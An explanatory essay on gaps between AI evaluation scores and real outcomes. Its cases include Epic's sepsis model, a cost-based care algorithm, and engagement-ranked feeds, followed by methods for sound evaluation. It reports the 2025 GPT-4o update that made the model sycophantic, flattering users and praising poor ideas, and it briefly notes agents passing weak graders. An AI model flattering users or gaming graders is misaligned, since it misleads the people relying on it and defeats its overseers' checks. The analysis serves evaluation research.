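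According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it and that Michigan's threshold was low. Epic said a low threshold suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the cases the model missed or changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also denied keeping the model secret, saying its customers can see the full formula.

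### Why the timing of an alert matters

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model's predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and calculated the AUC three times, each time discarding more of the late predictions. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that staff had begun to act.

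| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model performs slightly worse than chance. About 4.9% of patients had sepsis, so an alert that was right 5% of the time gave staff almost no information.

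Researchers call this problem *label leakage*. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, the order goes into the patient's record and raises the model's score. A test that counts every prediction then credits the model with a correct answer that came from the doctor's suspicion. In 85% of cases in this study, staff began to act before the patient met the definition of sepsis, so the records often contained signs of their suspicion that could affect the score.

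Some of the drop is unavoidable, because the record holds less information early in a stay. The strictest test may also be a little harsh, because the first sign of action was usually a lactate test, which a doctor might order as a precaution without suspecting sepsis. But when the researchers counted predictions made before a blood culture was ordered, the AUC was still only 0.53, close to chance. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan for *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that evaluators have to consider when in a clinician's work they are testing a model.

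### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic released the new version in 2022. It uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. Across these systems, the new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. When they counted only predictions made before staff began to act, the new model's AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, so the new version seems to have largely fixed the leak.

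Most of its alerts are still false. At Michigan, where its AUC was 0.82, the researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. About 41 of every 1,000 visits there involved sepsis, and the model flagged about 25 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 959 visits, or about 163, so only 13% of its alerts were correct. The AUC does not reflect this because it compares one sepsis patient with one other patient, whereas in a real hospital the others outnumber sepsis patients by more than 20 to one. Across the four systems, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

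The results also leave out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. These patients met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the model's scores until a blood count is available.

An AUC depends on which patients the evaluator includes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found an AUC of 0.89 for 198,494 visits to hospitals around Boston. About two-thirds of those patients went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis, so most were easy to tell apart from the sepsis cases. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The AUC also depended on the definition of sepsis. Three standard definitions identified 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases in the same visits and gave AUCs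 of 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89, respectively.

A clinical model's evaluation score also depends on whether the evaluator counts patients or predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both for 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. The usual method, which takes each patient's highest score, gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse sees on a shift. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours to spare their staff. When the researchers simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced useful later warnings.

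The 0.62 figure is probably lower than most hospitals would get, because these three had not retrained the model on their own patients. Hospitals that had got between 0.75 and 0.86 when researchers counted individual predictions over the next eight or twelve hours.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, below the range that Epic had reported. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a fair reason not to judge the current model by the 0.65 figure. But Wong and colleagues note in their 2026 study that more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the original model in August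 2025, so the old results still apply to those organisations' patients.

A separate Epic model for children has done worse. It caught 36% of the 189 sepsis cases in a study of 166,943 visits to eight New York emergency departments, and only 3% of its alerts were right, TechTarget reports in *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. Only about one visit in 900 involved sepsis, so assuming that no child had it would have been right 99.9% of the time. The article counts in the model's favour that a child without an alert had a 99% chance of not having sepsis, but this is weak evidence when sepsis is so rare. Epic objected that the study used different sepsis criteria from the model. It also pointed to a children's hospital in Atlanta that gave fluids to children with sepsis faster after it introduced the model.

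A small randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, tested whether an early-warning flag in the electronic record helped patients, which the accuracy figures above don't measure. When the flag also notified a pharmacist, emergency patients with sepsis got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. In the following 28 days they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for patients who got standard care. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* presents the result as a success for Epic's system. An imperfect alert can evidently help if it reaches someone whose job is to act on it, so a low AUC doesn't prove that a system is useless.

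### Cost in place of illness

The Epic model partly failed at its prediction task. Another widely used medical algorithm did its task well, but it had been given the wrong task. It selected patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are limited and are meant to go to the patients who need them most. Mondal and Bhardwaj include the case in their collection of deployments.

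Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using records from a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their predicted cost was in the top 3%.

The score worked as a forecast of cost, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the cut-off for the programme, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

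Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease. One sees a specialist every month, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work and misses most of his appointments, so his care costs $7,000. Ranking them by a perfect forecast of cost would put the first patient higher, although the second may need the programme more. Better data or a more powerful model could make the cost forecast more accurate, but wouldn't correct this ranking.

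This also explains why an ordinary accuracy test could not have found the fault. The researchers found it because they could compare the scores with separate records of the patients' health, including diagnoses and laboratory results.

The researchers then trained new versions of the algorithm on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The study's better-known result, an increase from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different calculation. That calculation starts with the original algorithm's selection and reassigns places to sicker Black patients until Black and White patients at the cut-off are equally ill.

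The researchers also worked with the algorithm's developer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. In a national data set, the excess illness of Black patients relative to White patients with the same score was 84% smaller with this version.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition gets into the record only if a doctor diagnoses it. People who see doctors less often have more undiagnosed illness, so the records may understate how ill the Black patients were. Predicted cost would be easier to defend as a target for a programme that aimed only to save money. Even then, the managers would need to know which costs the programme could prevent, since some very expensive patients would cost the same with or without extra help.

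### What people click and what they say they want

Social networks choose posts for each user from thousands of candidates. Many rank the posts by *engagement*, meaning actions such as clicks, likes, replies and shares. A typical system predicts the chance of each action, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a social network ranks posts with a formula that gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photographs have a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so their score is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A political insult has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so its score is 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, and the network puts it first. The reply may well be an angry one from a user who would rather not have seen the post, but the formula gives every reply the same weight.

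Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In a preregistered study, they asked Twitter users about the posts the algorithm had chosen for them and the posts a newest-first feed would have shown. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had picked for them.

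Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked posts by users' stated preferences. It contained less anger and hostility, but they warn that it might also reinforce echo chambers, in which people see mostly views they already hold. Users who enjoy reading only their own side will say so in a survey. Stated preferences are therefore another proxy, and they can conflict with a goal such as a well-informed public.

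Engagement has advantages as a signal. It covers almost every post a user sees, while few people answer surveys. It responds within minutes when someone's interests change. It can also reflect those interests more accurately than a survey, because people may tell a researcher that they want more foreign news and then never open any. For a company that sells advertising, time spent and clicks are also close to the outcome it wants, so the gap is mainly between the company's goal and the user's.

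Feeds without engagement ranking also have faults. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, randomly assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more content from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers found no significant change in their political polarisation. Even if engagement ranking shows people more hostility, the effect on their attitudes may be small or may take longer than three months to appear.

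A more recent field experiment suggests that a network can reduce hostility without making the feed dull. The experiment compared an engagement feed and a newest-first feed with a third that ranked toxic posts and very frequent posters lower and gave constructive conversations a better chance of being seen. Researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts while people enjoyed the platform as much as before, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). Because that feed changed several things at once, the result doesn't show which change mattered most. Two months is also too short to show whether people would eventually move to a more exciting rival.

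X, formerly Twitter, still seems to have the problem. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) describes a 2026 study in which researchers found that X's feed put engagement above everything else. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, attributes the result partly to differences between kinds of engagement. If he is right, X could improve its feed a good deal by changing how much weight it gives each kind, while still using engagement as a signal.

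### An update that users liked

Chatbot developers have a similar signal in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each reply. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made more use of this signal. OpenAI intended the update to make the assistant more helpful, but within days users were posting examples of it praising poor ideas and agreeing with whatever they said, a habit called *sycophancy*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

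OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes three kinds of evidence the company had before the release. Its *offline evaluations*, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did its *A/B tests*, in which a small random share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some expert testers who had talked with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model despite their doubts because the evaluations and A/B tests looked good, and later called this the wrong decision.

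Some hands-on testers worried about changes in GPT-4o's tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy among those it used to approve a release. It could have written one, since it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time.

An A/B test is a randomised trial, so the finding that users liked the new version was probably sound. But people often like replies that agree with them. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls the plan brave, and learn only months later that the advice was bad. In its first statement, quoted in part in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

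OpenAI thinks that the new signal also weakened an older one that had kept sycophancy in check. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an older reward model gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs favour the flattering reply by 0.9 to 0.5. If the new signal has a weight of *w* and the old one has 1 − *w*, the scores are

frank reply: 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering reply: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

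The frank reply scores higher as long as *w* is less than a third. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the older reward model is still included, unchanged. A developer who raised *w* in small steps would see little difference in the combined score across that point.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so in general.

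Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that after the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as it treats safety risks, so that they could block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. The company also said that it would test for sycophancy directly, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try new versions early. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had found OpenAI's first statement thin but welcomed the second, which he compared to the reports that engineers write after a system failure. Testing directly for sycophancy is the most useful of these changes because it adds a measurement that users' approval can't raise, whereas the volunteers might like the flattery too.

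OpenAI put an earlier version of GPT-4o back into service, then replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. So many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The complaints were good evidence that these users wanted the model, but not of whether its replies were good for them. A developer that relies on user approval cannot distinguish replies that users like from replies that benefit them.

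### What the records leave out

In all these cases, researchers or developers could use only what the system and its users happened to record. The usual definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counts as healthy. If the model missed that patient too, its prediction is recorded as correct. Social networks have no survey answers from people who have already left because they disliked them, and most ChatGPT users never rate a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

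A system can also change the records researchers use to judge it. If an alert makes a doctor order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who doesn't have sepsis, the patient may then meet the definition of sepsis, and the false alarm is counted as correct. An alert that leads to early treatment and prevents sepsis can also be counted as a false alarm. Hospitals can avoid both errors by running the model silently, storing its scores without showing them to staff. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both tested the new Epic model this way. Wong and colleagues could not do so in their 2026 study because the four health systems already relied on alerts to care for patients. They did check that the rate of sepsis had not changed after the new model was introduced, which is some reassurance.

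Another limit is *confounding*, which occurs when something other than the system affects both who gets it and how they do, or changes when the system is introduced. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, connected a different Epic score, the Deterioration Index, to automatic alerts for its rapid-response teams. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports an 18% reduction in mortality. Mortality is the outcome patients care about, and measuring it is far more informative than reporting another AUC. But the score and the faster response were introduced together, so the result can't show how much the score contributed. A simpler trigger, such as a nurse's judgement or a low blood pressure reading, might have saved as many lives if it had summoned the same teams.

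Differences between hospitals also make it hard to measure an alert's effect. If a hospital with an alert has fewer deaths than one without, the reason may be younger patients or more nurses. The alert's accuracy can differ too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model's accuracy varied by hospital in a study of more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals.

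The greatest obstacle to general conclusions is *publication bias*, the tendency for some results to reach the public more often than others. Researchers and journals are drawn to a famous product's failure but may not bother with a study showing that an obscure product works as advertised. Suppose 1,000 AI systems are in use and 50 of them fail badly. If researchers publish on half of the failures but only one in 100 of the successes, readers will see 25 failures and about 10 successes. They might conclude that about 70% of systems fail, when the true figure is 5%.

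Public records can also be biased toward success, because companies advertise their successes while many failures stay in private files. Wong and colleagues complained in 2021 that commercial prediction models had spread while documents on their performance remained confidential. OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistake, but users had already made the problem public, and a less noticeable fault might never have led to a report.

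The four cases therefore can't show how often deployed systems fall short of their scores. Even the pooled analysis of Epic's tools covers only 34 sites, while Epic counted 731 hospitals using the new sepsis model alone in August 2025. The sites that publish also tend to have research staff. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to randomly sample a complete list of systems in use and check every system in the sample, including those that nobody had complained about.

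## Designing evaluations around real outcomes

Records of deployed systems show what went wrong after people relied on a score. A team can prevent some of these failures while designing its evaluation. The remedies fit into seven steps, from choosing the outcome to protecting its measurement. Researchers have tested some of these steps and only proposed others.

### Name the outcome before choosing a score

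Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a framework called SCU-GenEval (Stakeholder-Centered Utility Evaluation). They developed it from their 28 cases, with nine from education, nine from health care, six from software and four from law. Besides proxy displacement, they see two recurring failures in these cases. *Temporal collapse* means mistaking what people can do today with AI help for lasting ability. *Distributional concealment* means hiding one group's bad results inside a good average.

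The evidence is stronger for some cases than for others. About 40% of the coding assistant Copilot's completions contained a recognised type of security weakness, whatever their pass rate on tests, and a legal research tool hallucinated on 33% of queries. But the claim that AI-written study notes "plausibly" harm retention is an inference from research on memory, with no cited measurements of students who used such notes.

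The framework has four stages:

1. List everyone the system will affect and what each of them wants from it.
2. For each goal, define the ability or result that should change, and choose a measure of it.
3. Predict how the system could improve or harm that ability over time, for example by letting a skill fade.
4. Measure the change for each group, more than once, and compare people working alone, the AI working alone and both together.

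Mondal and Bhardwaj define *utility* as the difference between what a person can do after using the system and what they could do before. "Before" can mean before the person ever used the system, or without it on the same day. The choice matters because using a system can change what a person can do without it. The Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did better while they had it and worse in the exam without it.

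In a hypothetical rollout of a coding assistant, the utility scores are +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. If seniors had 75% of the weight, juniors 20% and security 5%, the average would be about +0.2, and a manager who looked only at the average would approve a tool that made security worse.

This measurement is expensive, so Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest registering a plan before the rollout, using AI to simulate specific kinds of user, and using inexpensive metrics that cover only the cases relevant to one kind of user. They accept that a simulated user may share the blind spots of the system it tests, so they would calibrate simulations against real data and never certify a system on simulations alone. In the medical-advice trial, patients simulated by GPT-4o did far better than real people, which supports their caution.

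Nobody has tested whether organisations that follow the whole framework choose better systems. Its central idea, choosing the target first, has better evidence. Obermeyer's team and the developer of the care-management algorithm greatly reduced its bias against Black patients by changing its target from cost to a mixture of health and cost.

### Write new tasks and keep them private

A model can't have memorised a task written after its training ended. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The study found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most like their training data and on those least like it. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because problems that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier. The drop in some models' scores on GSM1k is clearer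 evidence of memorisation, because its new problems were modelled on those in the older GSM8K.

Using new tasks has been shown to remove one source of inflated scores, but it doesn't help if the grader is unfair or the tasks are unlike the real work.

Benchmarks also don't stay useful for long. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close to distinguish them well. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old. A team therefore needs a steady supply of new tasks, not just one fresh set.

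Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from checking it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model. According to Ganhotra, the company gave no results for other companies' models and didn't disclose what the benchmark contained or how it was vetted. One compromise is to let an independent auditor read the tasks and publish a report on them without releasing the tasks themselves.

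### Try to fool the grader

Before trusting a grader, a team can test it on work whose quality the team already knows. The grader should fail an agent that does nothing, pass a correct solution, and fail wrong answers that look right.

The first check takes only a few minutes, and it matters because an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. For the second, Zhu and colleagues recommend writing an automatic solver that completes every task, which exposes tasks that are broken or impossible. One correct solution isn't enough, though, because the maintainers' repairs pass every test in SWE-bench, including tests that other people's working repairs fail. A second solution, written by someone who hadn't read the first, would have exposed many of those faulty tests.

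Wrong answers for testing a grader take more imagination to devise than right ones. A programmer can break one part of a working repair and check whether the tests fail. If a grader looks for a phrase, an evaluator can submit a list of every possible answer, or put "not" in front of the right one. Zhu and colleagues give an example from tests that feed random numbers to a program. The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a test that uses only negative numbers would pass a program that always returns zero. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe a similar weakness in essay grading, where a commercial grader kept awarding marks to incoherent text from a program called BABEL.

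Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. This is direct evidence that checking the grader narrows the gap between scores and real task success. However, it comes from one benchmark with an unusually complex grading system, and simpler benchmarks would probably gain less.

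AI judges also need to be checked for both repeatability and position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments. Two judges already in commercial use had a repeatability above 0.95 but were severely biased by the order of the answers. A judge that always prefers the first answer is perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts don't depend on the answers' quality. An evaluator can detect this bias by swapping the order of the answers.

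The other check is to allow for agreement by chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If a judge and a person agree on 80% of answers but would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than simple agreement for every judge. A judge's rank also changed by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another, so teams have to test judges on their own kind of task.

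Ganhotra wants the results of such checks published, under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Next to each score, the publisher would state who reviewed the tasks, what the reviewers removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the publisher did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would give a second score for that part. Companies would have to do the same for their private benchmarks.

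The audit trail is only a proposal, and current practice is far from it. OpenAI published the overall results of its SWE-Bench Pro audit but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate scores without the broken tasks. An audit trail wouldn't make a score more accurate by itself, but a buyer who read it could discount the score.

### Correct the cheap score with a human sample

People can't judge every piece of work, but they can judge a random sample, and the sample shows how far the grader is off. Survey statisticians have long used this idea. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it into a general method for correcting the output of any machine-learning system. For a simple pass rate, the formula is:

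estimate = grader's pass rate on the large set + average of (human verdict − grader's verdict) on the sample

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. If the large set and the sample are separate, the standard error is:

√(variance of the differences / size of sample + variance of the grader's verdicts / size of large set)

Suppose a grader marks an agent's work on 2,000 tasks. The grader and human reviewers both mark the agent's work on another 200 tasks from the same source. The reviewers pass 13 of the 200, or 6.5%.

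A lenient grader passes 18% of the 2,000 tasks. Of the 200 that people also graded, it passes 37 (18.5%), including all 13 (6.5%) that people passed. Adjusting the grader's overall pass rate by the gap on those 200 tasks gives an estimate of 18 + (6.5 − 18.5), or 6%. The grader and the people disagree on 24 of the 200 tasks (12%), so the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/200 + 0.18 × 0.82/2,000), or about 2.5 points. The human verdicts alone have a standard error of √(0.065 × 0.935/200), or about 1.7 points, so the team would have gotten a more precise estimate without the grader.

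The correction depends on the false-pass rate. 200 tasks give a less precise estimate of a 12% false-pass rate than of a 6.5% success rate, so the correction adds more uncertainty than the 2,000 extra tasks remove.

Suppose a stricter grader passes 8.5% of both sets, again including all 13 tasks that people passed. It disagrees with people on only four of the 200 tasks. The estimate is 6.5%, and the standard error falls to 1.2 percentage points.

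Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed the problem with poor graders by giving the grader an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on the large set − grader's pass rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The best λ is larger when the grader's verdicts follow the human ones more closely. It is about 0.32 for the lenient grader and 0.70 for the strict one.

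| Standard error, in points | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Full correction | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Weighted correction | 1.5 | 1.0 |

With the weighted correction, the lenient grader is worth roughly 77 extra human verdicts and the strict one about 425. In practice, the team has to estimate λ from the same 200 tasks, so the gains will be a little less certain than the table suggests.

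Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the weighted method on six sets of machine translations. It reached the same precision as human-only evaluation with less human marking, and unlike the automatic scores it was unbiased. To compare two translation systems, the evaluator takes the difference between their human scores on each text and the difference between their automatic scores, then correlates the two. When automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human marking saved is roughly the square of this correlation, so a correlation of 0.63 saves about 40%. The evaluator can estimate the likely saving from a small sample.

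### Estimate the correction again for each model

A correction measured on one model's work may not hold for another's. Suppose the team had found that its grader passed 8.5% of an old agent's work when people passed 6.5%, and so subtracted 2 points from the grader's scores. If the same grader then passed 18% of a new agent's work, the team would report 16%. But if the new agent's work only looks more finished without being better, the pass rate from people could still be about 6%. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index went wrong in much this way after its designers had calibrated it on older models.

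Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the damage on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Two AI judges put it 13 and 12 points behind. Fiedler then applied a standard correction that uses a judge's error rates:

true accuracy = (share judged right + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

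*Sensitivity* is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Using one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 and 22 points behind, which was worse than no correction.

The reason is the denominator, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For one of the judges, it was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies every error, and the judge's error rates on one model's answers were wrong for the other's.

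The weighted method, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but misestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points. No correction works well when the judge is this poor, and Fiedler advises making a weaker claim. In mathematics, where the judges were better and the models nearly tied, the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead of 6 to 9 points.

A judge that is less accurate than the models it scores can rank them in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and ten more, while Model B gets all 100 right. Model A agrees with the judge on 90 questions, including ten that both get wrong. Model B agrees with the judge on only 80, so it receives the lower score even though it made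 no mistakes.

### Estimate slow outcomes early

Sampling works only if people can observe the outcome soon. A broadband company may care whether customers renew their contracts a year later, but it has to choose an agent now. Medical researchers call an early stand-in for a slow outcome a *surrogate outcome*.

The biostatistician Ross Prentice published a strict test for surrogates in 1989. The treatment has to affect the surrogate, and the surrogate has to predict the outcome. Also, once someone knows the surrogate, learning which treatment a person got must add nothing:

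P(outcome given surrogate and treatment) = P(outcome given surrogate)

This means that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate. Few single measures meet this condition. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several measures into a *surrogate index*, which takes three steps:

1. In old records that include the final outcome, fit a formula that predicts it from several early measures.
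2. In a new experiment, record only the early measures and use the formula to predict each person's outcome.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who got the treatment with the average for those who didn't.

They tested this on a job-training experiment in California. Employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the full nine years of data. The method has worked at least once outside AI. It relies on Prentice's condition holding for the combined measures, and on early measures still leading to later outcomes in the way the old records show.

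Even when a surrogate satisfies Prentice's condition, its average can rise while the real outcome gets worse. Suppose renewal depends only on a customer's satisfaction out of 10. Customers at 0 renew 20% of the time, customers at 5 renew 80% of the time and customers at 10 renew 85% of the time. The old agent leaves every customer at 5. The new one leaves 60% of customers at 10 and 40% at 0. Average satisfaction rises from 5 to 6, but renewals fall from 80% to 59%. A surrogate index would show this fall because it predicts each customer's renewal before averaging.

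A surrogate measure can predict the real outcome and still miss an intervention's other effects on that outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two such drugs in patients whose irregular heartbeats they did suppress. Of the 755 patients who took the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Irregular heartbeats did predict death, but the drugs affected survival in other ways.

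A surrogate measure validated on one treatment may not work for the next. Tuning an AI system on the surrogate increases this risk, because the system may find ways to raise it that were rare or absent in the records used to validate it.

The safest check is to keep measuring after release, by leaving a small random share of users on the old version for months and comparing them with those who moved to the new one. Google used long experiments of this general kind to study search advertising. In a 2015 paper, its researchers Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang reported that people who saw poor advertisements gradually learned to ignore advertisements in general, an effect that short tests had missed. The results helped persuade Google to halve the number of advertisements in mobile search. A similar long-term comparison could show whether people who get flattering advice from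 a chatbot end up worse off, which immediate ratings like those behind the GPT-4o update can't show.

A control group leaves some users without real improvements and requires the company to keep an old model running. It also can't protect the first users of a new model from harm.

### Keep the outcome measure out of reach

The broadband company's account inspections are useful because nobody tunes the agent on them. Developers can lose this advantage even without showing the agent the results. If they compare 50 versions and keep the one that inspectors rate highest, they have used the inspections to choose the agent, and part of that version's lead over the others is due to luck.

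A test also wears out if its owner reports too many scores, even if the answers stay secret. Suppose a contestant who knows nothing faces 1,000 yes-or-no questions and may submit as many answer sheets as they like. They submit 100 sheets of random guesses and learn only the total score of each. They reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then answer each question by majority vote among the 100 sheets. The combined sheet scores about 60%, but on new questions it would score 50%. In general, for moderate numbers of sheets:

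false gain ≈ 0.32 × √(number of sheets / number of questions)

With 10,000 questions, the same trick gains only about 3 points, so larger tests wear out more slowly.

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues designed a protection against this called the *reusable holdout*. An analyst works freely with a training set but can query the hidden test set, the holdout, only through a program. For each query, such as how accurate a certain model is, the program calculates the answer on both sets. If the two answers are close, it returns the one from the training set, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly random threshold, it returns the holdout's answer with a little random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the holdout can no longer be used. Only the noisy answers count toward this limit, so an analyst who seldom overfits can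 make an enormous number of queries.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on artificial data with random labels, which no method can predict with better than 50% accuracy. After an analyst used an ordinary holdout to choose which features to rely on, that same holdout gave an accuracy of 63%. The reusable holdout gave about 50%, the correct figure. A proof and a convincing demonstration support the method, but it needs a large holdout and a training set from the same source. A team with 200 human verdicts has too few to offset the noise the method adds, and a buyer usually has no training set.

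Public benchmarks haven't always become unreliable as fast as this theory allows. After years of reuse, models still ranked in nearly the same order on ImageNet as on new photographs. Researchers don't usually submit random guesses and combine them. Automated agents are a greater concern because they can make thousands of attempts and keep whatever raises the score.

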